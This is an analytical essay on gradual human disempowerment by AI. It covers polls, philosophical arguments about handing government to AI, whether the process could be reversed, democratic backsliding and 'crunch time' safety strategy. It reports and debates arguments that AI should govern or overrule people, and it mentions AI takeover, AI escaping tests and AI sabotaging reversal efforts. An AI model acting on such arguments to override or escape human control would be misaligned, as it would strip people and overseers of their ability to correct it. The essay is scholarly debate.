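Slow delegation has drawn no comparable response. Nobody appears to have paused training because companies were handing too many decisions to AI. The share of American firms using AI rose over the year to about a quarter. A pause in training might delay more capable systems, but it would not remove the ones that offices already use.

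This does not mean that people haven't noticed. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked Americans which consequences of AI they considered a high risk:

| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks into secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
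| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Nearly twice as many people worried about losing the ability to decide for themselves as about extinction, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all saw a high risk of it. Of the five questions, this one is the closest to gradual disempowerment, but it concerns personal dependence on AI. People who can still think for themselves might have no influence over their employer or government. The pollsters also supplied the list of risks, and it is easier to agree that a risk is high when a pollster mentions it than to notice it unprompted.

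Much of this worry came before the incidents. In August 2025, 67% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI would have consequences beyond our control, and 71% were worried about permanent job losses, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. In September 2026, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the earlier poll was about the same size, the three-point rise could easily be chance. The incidents may have influenced companies and senators more than public opinion.

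Most Americans also agree that something should be done. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Straits Times reports that 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and only 13% thought it would be bad. But these questions do not distinguish fear of rogue AI from fear of relying on AI too much. People can agree to slow AI down without agreeing on what is wrong, and a safeguard that keeps AI agents inside a test environment would not help a council that no longer reads its software's recommendations.

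CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few thought the country should stop developing AI completely. More workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than thought it would make them harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them personally, so at least 7% believed both. People who believe both have reason to keep using AI while hoping that others will stop. Boin and colleagues would expect a society to be slow to act against something that so many of its members find useful.

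Others feel unable to act. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Jedlička can cite much of this as evidence for his view. The public is not passive, and the Los Angeles Times notes that even the leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. They were responding partly to what they expected future AI to do, which is the kind of anticipation he describes. But this anticipation has not redirected AI's development so far. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, and The Straits Times reported in September that little federal action had followed the calls for it. In Kingdon's terms, people were worried about the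 problem, but the politicians who could act on it were not ready to.

The year is also a limited test of whether people would respond to a slow loss of control. Most executives still said that AI had not affected employment at their firms, so people may not have lost much influence yet. A weak response to a small loss does not show that they would ignore a large one.

Some responses to delegation came without a dramatic incident. The European Union passed a law in 2024 that will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it. The writers had noticed the threat, agreed that it was urgent and acted before AI could do their jobs, and they won partly because the studios still needed them.

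## Is it a catastrophe if people accept every step?

Hollywood's screenwriters fought over AI because they expected to lose from it. People who expected to gain would have much less reason to fight. Suppose a country hands its offices, courts and ministries to AI over forty years, and a majority of voters approves each step. Incomes triple and people live longer. The country still holds elections, but its AI systems carry out the same policies no matter who wins. If people chose all this and live better because of it, it is hard to say what they have lost.

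Whether AI would serve people this well is a separate dispute. The example assumes it would, because otherwise almost everyone would agree that something had gone wrong.

### The case for handing over

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and that refusing to could be a grave mistake. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better in all three respects. He would find it reasonable if governments came to see human decision-making as a security risk, and compares this to how few adults would let a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted.

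The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a longer case for handing power to AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The essay argues that AI could be kinder and cleverer than any human government, and quick enough to handle a period of very fast change. It points out that voters already hand most decisions to representatives. It suggests that democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions, since nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. It also argues that most future minds could be digital and that humans might neglect them on an enormous scale, which would make the harm of taking power from humans small by comparison.

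Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AI that had a good record in less important jobs, such as running a company, and that would change its values when given a better argument. There would also have to be strong evidence that it was not secretly scheming. The voters in the example might have approved every step without asking for any of this.

Scott Alexander defends a similar position in *Against Against Handover*. He sees the state as a service provider, and he would automate the legislature as readily as rubbish collection if robot legislators kept order and shared out wealth better than human ones. He asks whether voters would reject an AI presidential candidate that was wiser, more honest and closer to their own views than the other candidates. But people who elected such a president could vote it out four years later, which the voters in the example cannot do.

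### The case for self-government

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose. In their scenario, almost all economic activity might eventually go into building computers and running calculations for goals that mean nothing to people. That would be a waste as well as a loss of control, and nearly everyone would regret the waste. If AI used the resources well, only people who value choosing for its own sake would still call the loss enormous.

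Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, values human control over the future for its own sake. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, and an employee of a big AI company had told her that he saw no alternative to humanity's permanent disempowerment once superintelligence arrived. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities. She objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they did not decide, and doubts that they would still be useful to one another. She also asks what democracy would mean there, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. Her evidence about opinion in San Francisco is anecdotal, but her objection about consent does not depend on how many people hold the view she criticises.

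Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, compares people in such a future to passengers in a very nice car. In *The Silent Consensus* he argues that a citizen does not lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement, and should not lose it because a machine is cleverer. This is a fair reply to Davidson's comparison with a ten-year-old. Parents also expect a ten-year-old to grow up and take over, whereas the voters in the example would stay in the same position for life.

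### How well off are these people?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and their main theories give different verdicts on the example:

- If a good life is one that feels good, these people have lost nothing.
- If a good life means getting what you want, most of them may be doing very well. But someone who wants to help govern her country is not, even if she agrees with every policy.
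- If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge and friendship, running their own society might be among them. They have then lost something, though greater wealth and health might make up for it.

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is the standard objection to judging lives only by how they feel. The machine would give its user any experience she liked while she floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay. Some of the original reluctance may have been a preference for the life people already had. Similarly, people who have always voted could dislike the idea of an AI government partly because they prefer what they already have.

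### Is a kind master still a master?

The people in the example might be well off but not free. On the usual liberal view, a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with her choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds instead that freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with her, even power they never use. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced the idea to ancient Rome and its image of a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an order, but he could start tomorrow, so the slave is not free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who learns to keep his master in a good mood. The slave's life improves, but it would be strange to say that he becomes freer.

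Pettit does not object to delegation as such. In one example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back tomorrow.

Whether the AI in the example dominates people depends on what counts as control. Some of Pettit's followers think power is controlled if it reliably follows rules that everyone knows. An AI government that always obeyed a published constitution might pass this test, provided it could not drop the constitution at will. Others think the people affected must control the power themselves, and on that view the AI fails because people's votes change nothing. If thousands of AI systems were competing and none was in charge, it would be less clear who was dominating people,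 and philosophers disagree about whether an impersonal system can dominate anyone.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence and concludes that people would be like the pets of kind owners. He argues that even an AI that consulted people before every decision would dominate them, because citizens' final check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

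Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that by the same reasoning people should hope God does not exist. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that could overrule people would stop it. Luck prefers the AI that could overrule people, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them doing something terrible. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would use its power this well.

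Luck's argument supports an AI that can veto an atrocity, but not the government in the example, which ignores its voters even when they want something harmless. By his own standard, an AI that respected freedom would let voters decide where to build the new hospital.

### What if people stop wanting control?

Suppose a survey in the example country finds that 90% of people do not mind that their votes change nothing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained why such answers can mislead. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, in which a person stops wanting something because she cannot have it, usually without noticing. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want something else.

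The 90% might be like the fox, or they might always have found politics tedious and be glad to be rid of it, as many people are glad to avoid jury service. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but Elster's work suggests a way to try. If someone is free to have a thing and still does not want it, the lack of choice cannot be the reason. The country could therefore give one region real power over its schools and hospitals for ten years. If people there used it and wanted to keep it, the contentment elsewhere would look like sour grapes. If they asked the AI to take over again, their consent would mean much more.

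Adaptive preferences can make people better off. A person who loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting is better off for having adapted, and her happiness counts. The concern is using people's contentment to justify the arrangement that produced it. In the scenario Davidson built to test his own view, people adopted beliefs that excused whatever they were already doing, so their approval was not independent evidence that they were doing well.

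### Does agreeing to each step mean agreeing to the total?

A majority can approve every step towards a result that everybody opposes. Suppose three equal groups of voters vote on three handovers. Each group's score for a handover counts everything the group cares about, including its own influence.

| Handover | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs the courts | −3 | +1 | +1 |
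| AI runs the schools | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| AI runs the police | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each handover wins by two groups to one. If the country voted on all three together, every group would vote no.

Even a single voter can agree to each step without agreeing to the overall result. She might let AI judges decide cases because elected politicians could change the law if the judges went wrong. Ten years later, she might let AI write the laws because the courts could strike down bad ones. AI judges would then be checking AI legislators. Each decision was reasonable given the safeguard she had in mind, but together they removed both safeguards. Quinn's self-torturer also agrees to every step, but unlike the voter, he knows from the start where the dial ends.

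A vote on the whole programme would avoid both problems if people could see in advance what the programme contained. It would give the result much better support than forty years of separate votes, but it would not settle how long the agreement should last.

### How long can an agreement last?

John Stuart Mill thought society should not enforce a contract in which a person sold himself into slavery, because the person would be using his freedom to give it up for good. Handing control to AI resembles that contract if the handover is irrevocable, but is more like Andrea's arrangement with Bob if it can be revoked.

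Someone who cares only about welfare would value the right to cancel as insurance. Suppose life under human government is worth 60, life under a good AI government 100 and life under a bad one 0, and the chance of a good one is 80%. The expected values are:

- human government: 60
- irrevocable handover: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
- revocable handover: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92

The right to cancel is worth 12 points here if people would notice a bad government and could remove it without losing anything. But even the irrevocable handover scores higher than refusing. Someone who shares Pettit's view would object to that handover even if the AI were certain to govern well.

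Consent is even harder to establish across generations. John Locke argued in the 17th century that a person's promises bind him but cannot bind his children. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the adults alive when it passed would be dead. Madison replied that later generations also inherit improvements and may owe something in return. His point has some force in the example country, where children would inherit long lives and high incomes, but people can owe something for what they inherit and still keep the power to change it.

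Supporters of handing over control argue instead that every generation loses control of the future anyway. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people accept this even though their descendants will have different values. Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, saying he would be fairly happy to give even unaligned AI some control of the future, just as he would give some to human children who did not share all his values. The comparison works for someone who cares equally about all minds, but not for someone who thinks each human generation should have its turn, because later generations would never get one after an irrevocable handover.

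Refusing to hand over control also affects people who had no say, since they would miss whatever AI could have given them. But they could usually choose to hand it over later. That would be too late if they faced a danger that only AI could deal with in time, which is one reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for not leaving humans in charge.

### Which views make it an existential catastrophe?

The table compares two versions of the example. In one, ordinary votes change nothing, but a vote to end the arrangement would still succeed. In the other, nothing people could do would end it.

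| What matters most | People could end it | People could never end it |
|---|---|---|
| How good lives feel | No loss | No loss, unless far better lives were possible |
| Getting what one wants | A lesser loss for people who want to govern | The same, and possibly for more people later |
| Several goods, including self-government | A lesser loss | A lesser loss, or a catastrophe if self-government counts for enough |
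| Freedom from uncontrolled power | Little or no loss | A grave loss, and a catastrophe if wealth cannot make up for it |
| The welfare of all minds, including digital ones | Possibly a gain | Possibly a larger gain, so that refusing might be the catastrophe |

An existential catastrophe has to be drastic as well as permanent, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the value of humanity's future is the sum of people's welfare, W, and their self-government, S. If they lose all of S and none of W, the share of value they lose is

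S / (W + S)

Greaves suggested that losing 50% or 90% of the future's value might count as a catastrophe. For the loss of self-government to meet the 50% threshold, self-government would have to be worth more than all future welfare, and for the 90% threshold, more than nine times as much. Most people who value both wouldn't value self-government that highly, so they should probably call the outcome a serious loss rather than an existential catastrophe.

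Adding the value of welfare to the value of self-government may be a mistake, though. If welfare is worth very little to people who have no say in their own lives, multiplying them is more accurate, and losing all self-government would leave almost nothing of value. Kulveit and colleagues' claim is easiest to defend on that view, or if the AI also wastes most of the resources it controls.

People who are unsure which view is right have a good reason to insist on being able to end the arrangement. That ability would prevent what people who value freedom consider the worst outcome, and people who care only about human welfare would lose little by keeping it. Bentham's Bulldog could still object that humans might use this power to take rights away from digital minds.

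## Could it be reversed once it was recognised?

A country could keep the legal right to take decisions back from AI but be unable to use it, for example because nobody remembered how to do the work. Davidson thinks people would probably act before then. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that they could deal with the problems as they appeared, so most of the work on them can wait.

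Davidson gives three reasons. People will understand the problem much better once it has begun. They will also have powerful AI to help them, unless it is so badly misaligned that it sabotages the effort. And if everyone were about to lose even basic necessities, they would all have a very strong incentive to prevent it. A coup or an AI takeover is different, because by the time people see it coming it may be too late, and whoever is behind it will fight back. If AI systems are not seeking power, he finds it hard to see why people could never work together to rein them in.

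### What could close the way back

These reasons assume that people could still change course once they understood the problem. Waiting could make that harder, partly because skills take longer to rebuild the longer they go unused. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies were at worst out of practice, but a profession that stops recruiting eventually has nobody left who can train newcomers.

Imagine a tax office with 30,000 inspectors who each work for 30 years, so 1,000 retire every year. It switches to AI and stops hiring. If it later decides to return to human inspectors, each inspector can train one newcomer every three years, and the newcomers can then train others.

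| Years without hiring | Inspectors left | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 3 years |
| 20 | 10,000 | 6 years |
| 25 | 5,000 | 9 years |
| 29 | 1,000 | 15 years |
| 30 | 0 | Nobody left to teach |

These times are optimistic because they ignore inspectors who retire during the rebuilding. But AI could teach new inspectors, which is the sort of help Davidson has in mind.

Society could also come to depend on AI systems that it cannot switch off without serious disruption. A supermarket chain whose AI predicts demand very accurately might keep only two days' food in stock and sell its warehouses. Human planners would need those warehouses, so switching off the AI would empty the shelves, even if the chain rehired all its former planners.

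But people could regain control of the work without doing it themselves. A city could let AI keep running its buses and take back only decisions about routes. That would be easy if the AI did what the city asked, so Davidson's argument is stronger for recovering authority than for recovering jobs. The city would still need officials who knew enough about buses to give sensible instructions.

It is also unclear who the helpful AI would work for. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Kulveit responds to alignment researchers who expect future aligned AI to solve the problem. He doubts that a person would have a faithful AI representative running in their garage. A powerful company or government would probably have built the aligned AI, and by then weaker AI would already have changed what that institution needed from people. An AI that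 served such an institution well might have no reason to help people take back control.

People who wanted a reversal would also have less bargaining power than they have now, which weakens Davidson's point about incentives. People facing hunger would have a strong reason to act, but they could not threaten to strike if nobody employed them.

Finally, a country that took work back from AI could fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one grows by 2% a year while the other delegates everything it can to AI and grows by 10%. After 20 years the second economy is about four and a half times as large. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. An agreement between the leading countries would remove this pressure, and Davidson expects them to be few enough to reach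 one.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of ordinary life that changing it is slow and expensive.

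One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 20th century, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was the problem the commissioners could see, and nobody could have confidently predicted what cars would do to cities. Decades later the effects were obvious, but by then millions of people lived in places where they needed a car.

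Davidson stresses how little people now know about gradual disempowerment, while Kulveit and colleagues stress how hard it may be to change anything later. Both could be right. A government that had written detailed rules for AI in 2015 would probably have said little about chatbots. A government that waits until 2045 may depend on AI to draft the rules, enforce them and collect the taxes that fund this work.

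Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply if they turned out to be wrong. A hospital could follow this advice by having some doctors read scans without AI every week. A council could buy software from two suppliers and rehearse working without either. Neither precaution requires anyone to know exactly how people might lose influence, so Davidson's reasons for waiting do not apply to them. But they cost money, and a private hospital that kept spare doctors would charge more than one that didn't. Competition would push hospitals to drop the precaution unless the law required it or somebody paid for it.

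### How often do democracies recover?

No society has yet lost control to AI and tried to get it back. The closest evidence comes from countries that gradually lost their democracy.

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that the most blatant attacks on democracy, such as open-ended military coups and election-day fraud, had become less common since the Cold War. Elected leaders now more often weaken the courts, the press and other checks on their power one at a time, usually by legal means such as a referendum or a parliamentary vote. They also tilt elections well before polling day, for instance by keeping rivals off the ballot. Opponents struggle to rally people against such changes because no single one looks like the end of democracy.

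V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, measures these declines. It uses the term autocratization for any process that makes a country significantly less democratic. Democracy breaks down if the country becomes an autocracy, which may still hold elections. In a U-turn, the decline leads fairly quickly to a recovery.

Between 1900 and 2023, 99 such declines began in democracies. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them, and only nine were stopped before that happened. However, 46% of the declines ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down. In Zambia, a recent example, the government began restricting free speech and assembly after 2011, and by 2021 President Edgar Lungu seemed secure. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the opposition had been organising quietly. It unexpectedly won that year's election.

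Nord and colleagues also counted declines that began in autocracies. They found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. Turnarounds followed 48% of all declines and 70% of those in the last 30 years. In 93% of the turnarounds, the country ended up about as democratic as before, or more so.

Speed seems to matter a great deal. The successful countries halted the decline about four years after it began, on average, and reversed it after about six. V-Dem found no democracy that had broken down, declined for more than a decade and then returned to its previous level, with the possible exception of Bolivia, whose recovery was still under way in January 2025. This does not prove that delay causes failure, because countries with strong courts and a united opposition may recover early, leaving only the hardest cases among the long declines.

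Democratic recoveries often fail to last. The political scientist Nic Cheeseman and his colleagues studied countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994. Nine out of ten had failed to sustain their recovery for five years, he said in Spokane Public Radio's *After backsliding, democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile* (2026). Somer and McCoy's *Alarm or Caution?* (2026) applied a stricter test, whether countries had regained their original quality of democracy. Of 25 countries that had backslid since 1990, it found only four that had done so, and three of those recoveries were less than five years old.

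These results are compatible, because a country can return to democracy without staying democratic. V-Dem reports that 54% of breakdowns in the last 30 years ended in a U-turn. If nine in ten of those recoveries failed within five years, only about 5% of breakdowns would have led to a lasting recovery. The 5% is a rough estimate because the results are based on different lists of countries.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, give two main reasons for the failures. Authoritarian rule does lasting damage, and new governments are tempted to keep the powers their predecessors took. Something similar could happen with AI. A party might win an election by promising to return decisions to people, then keep automated surveillance because it helps the party stay in office.

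### Where the comparison fails

When countries lost their democracy, their citizens still mattered economically and militarily. According to V-Dem, most of the recent democratic recoveries involved some combination of independent courts, elections, opposition parties, the press and mass protest. All of these work better when a government needs people to do its work and carry out its orders.

A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but thought this held only while the economy depended on people. Countries where AI did most of the work would therefore probably recover less often than V-Dem's figures suggest. Protests can fail even today. A reader of Kulveit's post gave the example of Belarus, where President Lukashenko stayed in power even though people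 protested after he claimed to have won an election.

Other differences could make gradual disempowerment easier or harder to reverse. A backsliding democracy usually has a leader who will fight to keep power. Gradual disempowerment might have no such leader, which is why Davidson expects less resistance to a reversal. But voters can end some backsliding by removing the leader, as Brazilians did in 2022, while an election can't end the competition between companies.

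Foreign help could also be scarcer. Diplomatic pressure and support from abroad contributed to many U-turns, though they worked only where a strong movement for democracy already existed. If every major country had delegated its government to AI, there might be nobody outside to help.

### What could people do about it?

Supporters and critics of the argument have suggested several remedies, some of which people could adopt long before they were sure they needed them.

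A government could require a person to make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison or refuse them a loan. This would give someone the authority to say no. But employers would gain by obeying the rule only on paper. A bank that decided 400 loans a day would need about 17 officers to spend 20 minutes on each. If the AI decided well without them, the bank could save 16 salaries by having one officer approve all 400 of the AI's decisions without reviewing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try harder to get round such rules the more the rules cost them.

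Limits on AI ownership would stop AI systems from owning assets or trading on their own account. That would block the route Millidge feared, in which independent agents build up their own wealth. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* thought governments were unlikely to give AI strong property rights anyway until they were confident it shared human values, because AI with rights would cost more to use. But companies can already own assets, and if an AI system ran a company whose human shareholders only collected dividends, humans would still legally own it. Davidson would want a person to ultimately own any such company, but that person would not have to direct it.

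Taxes on AI income could support people who had lost their wages, and Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using the money to subsidise human work in key sectors. If a teacher costs $50,000 a year and an AI tutor costs $10,000, a subsidy of $40,000 would let a school choose the teacher at no extra cost. Even if the tutor were free, the subsidy would not need to exceed the teacher's salary, although the school might still choose the tutor if it were much better. But it is hard to tell which income comes from AI. A law firm with three partners and a thousand AI systems could claim that the partners had earned all its profits, or report those profits in whichever country taxed them least. People would also depend on the state to keep paying.

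Broad capital ownership, as in Davidson's plan for everyone to live on investment returns, would reduce that dependence, but building it up might take a long time. Each person would need a fund of $600,000 to receive $30,000 a year at a 5% return. If the government paid $10,000 a year into each person's fund and reinvested the returns, reaching that amount would take about 28 years. If AI raised returns to 10%, each person would need only $300,000, which would take about 15 years. A government that waited until wages had collapsed would be starting very late, unless it transferred existing shares from their owners, who would resist. Even with broad ownership, someone who owned a tiny part of every company would have an income but very little say in what the companies did.

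AI delegates would act for individuals. A tenant's delegate might read every planning proposal in her town, object to the ones that would raise her rent, and negotiate a compromise with other people's delegates. Davidson thinks that giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing an automated state. Kulveit and colleagues also propose such delegates, because they could keep up when decisions move too fast for people to take part. The main weakness, which Kulveit raised about helpful AI in general, is that a company or government would build the delegates and might shape their goals. Even perfectly loyal delegates could fail to agree. Two countries in an arms race might each send an excellent AI diplomat and still not trust the other to disarm.

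The last proposal is to require laws, and AI's work in science and government, to be simple enough for people to understand without AI's help. A parliament could test a draft law by asking 200 citizens to predict how it would apply to ten cases, and reject it if most of them got the answers wrong. People could then notice a bad law and argue against it. But some good rules are complicated because they deal with complicated problems, and if a country refused to use any medicine its scientists could not explain, some patients would die who would have been saved elsewhere. Understanding a law also doesn't give people the power to change it.

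Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, partly because they would need to apply in many countries at once. They hope these measures would give people time to find a more robust solution. They also say nobody has convincingly described how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept real influence. In January 2025 they wrote that no one had "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they thought it was still possible to intervene.

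### Why people pass the problem elsewhere

Several of these remedies depend on some other part of society working properly. Taxes help only if the government spends the money on people, and that depends on voters whom AI has not manipulated. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which the pea always turns out to be under a different cup. When he tells people that AI could take away their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he says the state might stop needing its citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will protect them. When he says culture could drift too, they suggest an economic or political solution.

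Kulveit objects that although each reply is reasonable by itself, the falling need for people weakens all of them at once. He has heard such replies most often from specialists in one field, who assume that the solution lies in a field they know less about.

He also describes a "flinch", in which clever people follow the argument for a while and then switch to a more familiar subject. An economist might start discussing whether machines will ever give better massages than people, and an AI safety researcher might decide that the argument just repeats Christiano's story. Kulveit thinks incentives play a part, since AI companies grew out of worries about dangerous technology, not about what happens to the economy if the technology works as intended. In early 2025 he estimated that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously. But he admitted that he did not really know what was going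 on.

Kulveit's readers offered simpler explanations. One had stopped after the summary because the scenario seemed unlikely for several reasons, and thought Kulveit was wrong to psychoanalyse people who did the same. Another said that busy people dismiss grand theories about AI quickly because most are bad and take a long time to check. A third wanted Kulveit to describe in detail what a state or a democracy might look like after five years of cheap AI labour, so that people who expected the state to solve the problem could see where they disagreed. These are fair replies to the claim that people flinch from the argument, since they can ignore it for reasons other than fear.

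The shell game charge is more serious, but relying on another system is a mistake only if that system is likely to fail at the same time. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 30% chance of failing to protect people's influence. The chance that all three fail is about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if the failures are independent, but 30% if one cause makes them all fail together.

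## What does a slow risk imply for watching one critical period?

The arrival of AI that can do nearly all human work could make the economy, culture and the state all fail to protect people's influence at the same time. Many people who work on AI safety would concentrate on crunch time, the period around that arrival. But they are mostly thinking of takeovers and weapons, and people watching for those dangers might miss a loss of control that began earlier or continued for decades afterwards.

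### The case for concentrating on crunch time

The case rests on three premises:

1. Most of the risk arises when AI first matches people.
2. What happens then settles the future.
3. Attention is limited, so most of it belongs there.

Ajeya Cotra, a former adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, defended the first premise in detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025. She thinks AI will probably outperform the best human experts at any computer-based work in the early 2030s. Once AI does nearly all the research that improves AI, ten to thirty years of ordinary progress might take a year or two, or even six months. Systems that were not very dangerous at the start of that period could be impossible to control by the end.

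Cotra's plan is to notice when this begins and then switch as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people. AI would work on alignment, fix software flaws before criminals found them, prepare defences against new diseases and help people reach agreements. A funder might keep billions of dollars in reserve for this work.

The plan needs a period of perhaps six months to a year in which AI is capable enough to help but not yet able to overpower people. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot". He suggests that if people can hold AI development back for only a limited time, they might do best to do it during this period, because AI could then do much of the safety work during the pause. He doesn't think the argument is decisive, because there may be no sweet spot, and practising restraint earlier might make it easier later.

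The second premise comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2021) argued in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* that advanced AI could lead to a civilisation whose values stay fixed for billions of years. In *Call to Vigilance*, he asks readers to do whatever is clearly useful now and otherwise prepare to act "when the time comes". His critical period is much longer than Cotra's. He put the chance of AI powerful enough to transform the world at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

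None of the three recommends ignoring everything else. Cotra said people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time" to start work, because some defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, take too long to build.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the critical period is already here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping it. His proposed laws include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

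### What slow erosion changes

Even if the first premise is true, much of the risk can fall outside the critical period. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover during a two-year crunch time, and a further 10% chance that people lose control gradually over the following 30 years. Two thirds of the risk falls in crunch time, and each year of it is 30 times as dangerous as a later year. Those two years deserve much closer watching, but a third of the risk would remain if the watching then stopped.

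The second premise is more vulnerable. Crunch time would settle the future if it ended in a takeover, but it might end with well-behaved AI and every company still free to replace its staff with AI. If people's influence were falling by 3% a year, someone who watched for two years would see a drop of about 6%, which would look like good news compared with the disaster everyone had feared.

Losing influence before crunch time could also make crunch time more dangerous. Cotra thinks an alarm about runaway AI research would have to start a society-wide conversation, as the alarm about COVID-19 did, and that a small group of officials with private information would struggle to start one. Her plan therefore works best if the public can still put pressure on companies and governments. If weaker AI had already taken away most workers' bargaining power, fewer people could apply that pressure. So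 even someone who accepts the first two premises has reason to watch for slow changes before crunch time.

The third premise doesn't specify what people should watch. Someone watching for dramatic events might check whether AI can design a weapon or has escaped from a test, but neither check would reveal whether a ministry could still write a budget without AI. Some of the signals Cotra wants are more useful here, such as how many changes to a company's code AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed, and how much high-level authority the company has given it. But she would collect this information inside AI companies, where very fast progress would begin, while people might lose influence sooner in banks or courts.

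Cotra would also like the world to spend 10 or 20 years on changes that might otherwise take one year. That would give people more time to make AI safe, but crunch time would then last as long as gradual disempowerment takes in some forecasts. Throughout that period, offices could keep delegating work to AI that was already very capable.

### What defenders of the crunch-time view can reply

The critical period may decide whether people have trustworthy AI to help with slower problems. Aligned AI could audit ministries, help countries negotiate and warn people that they were losing influence. If developers failed to align AI, a thirty-year record of human influence might be useless, because AI could take over before anyone finished the record. On this view, slow problems are real, but people should deal with them second.

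This is a good reason to put alignment first, but aligned AI would not automatically solve the slower problem. Cotra expects early AI to be best at work that resembles software engineering and worse at negotiation, moral philosophy and designing policy. She also thinks companies will probably fail to switch enough AI to safety work, so that a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very clever people might assign only 100 to it. Carlsmith notes that delegating safety work could itself reduce people's understanding and control, even if the AI behaved broadly as intended, though he mentions this only in a footnote, among several lesser concerns.

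Another reply is that during crunch time, people may hand AI the tasks that are hardest to take back. Having people approve every step would slow AI research, so Cotra expects that AI would also have to do most of the management and reviewing. Governments might rush to hand cyberdefence to AI in the same months, because human defenders would be too slow. Emergency arrangements can last a long time. Britain still has the income tax that Robert Peel brought back in 1842 for what was meant to be three years.

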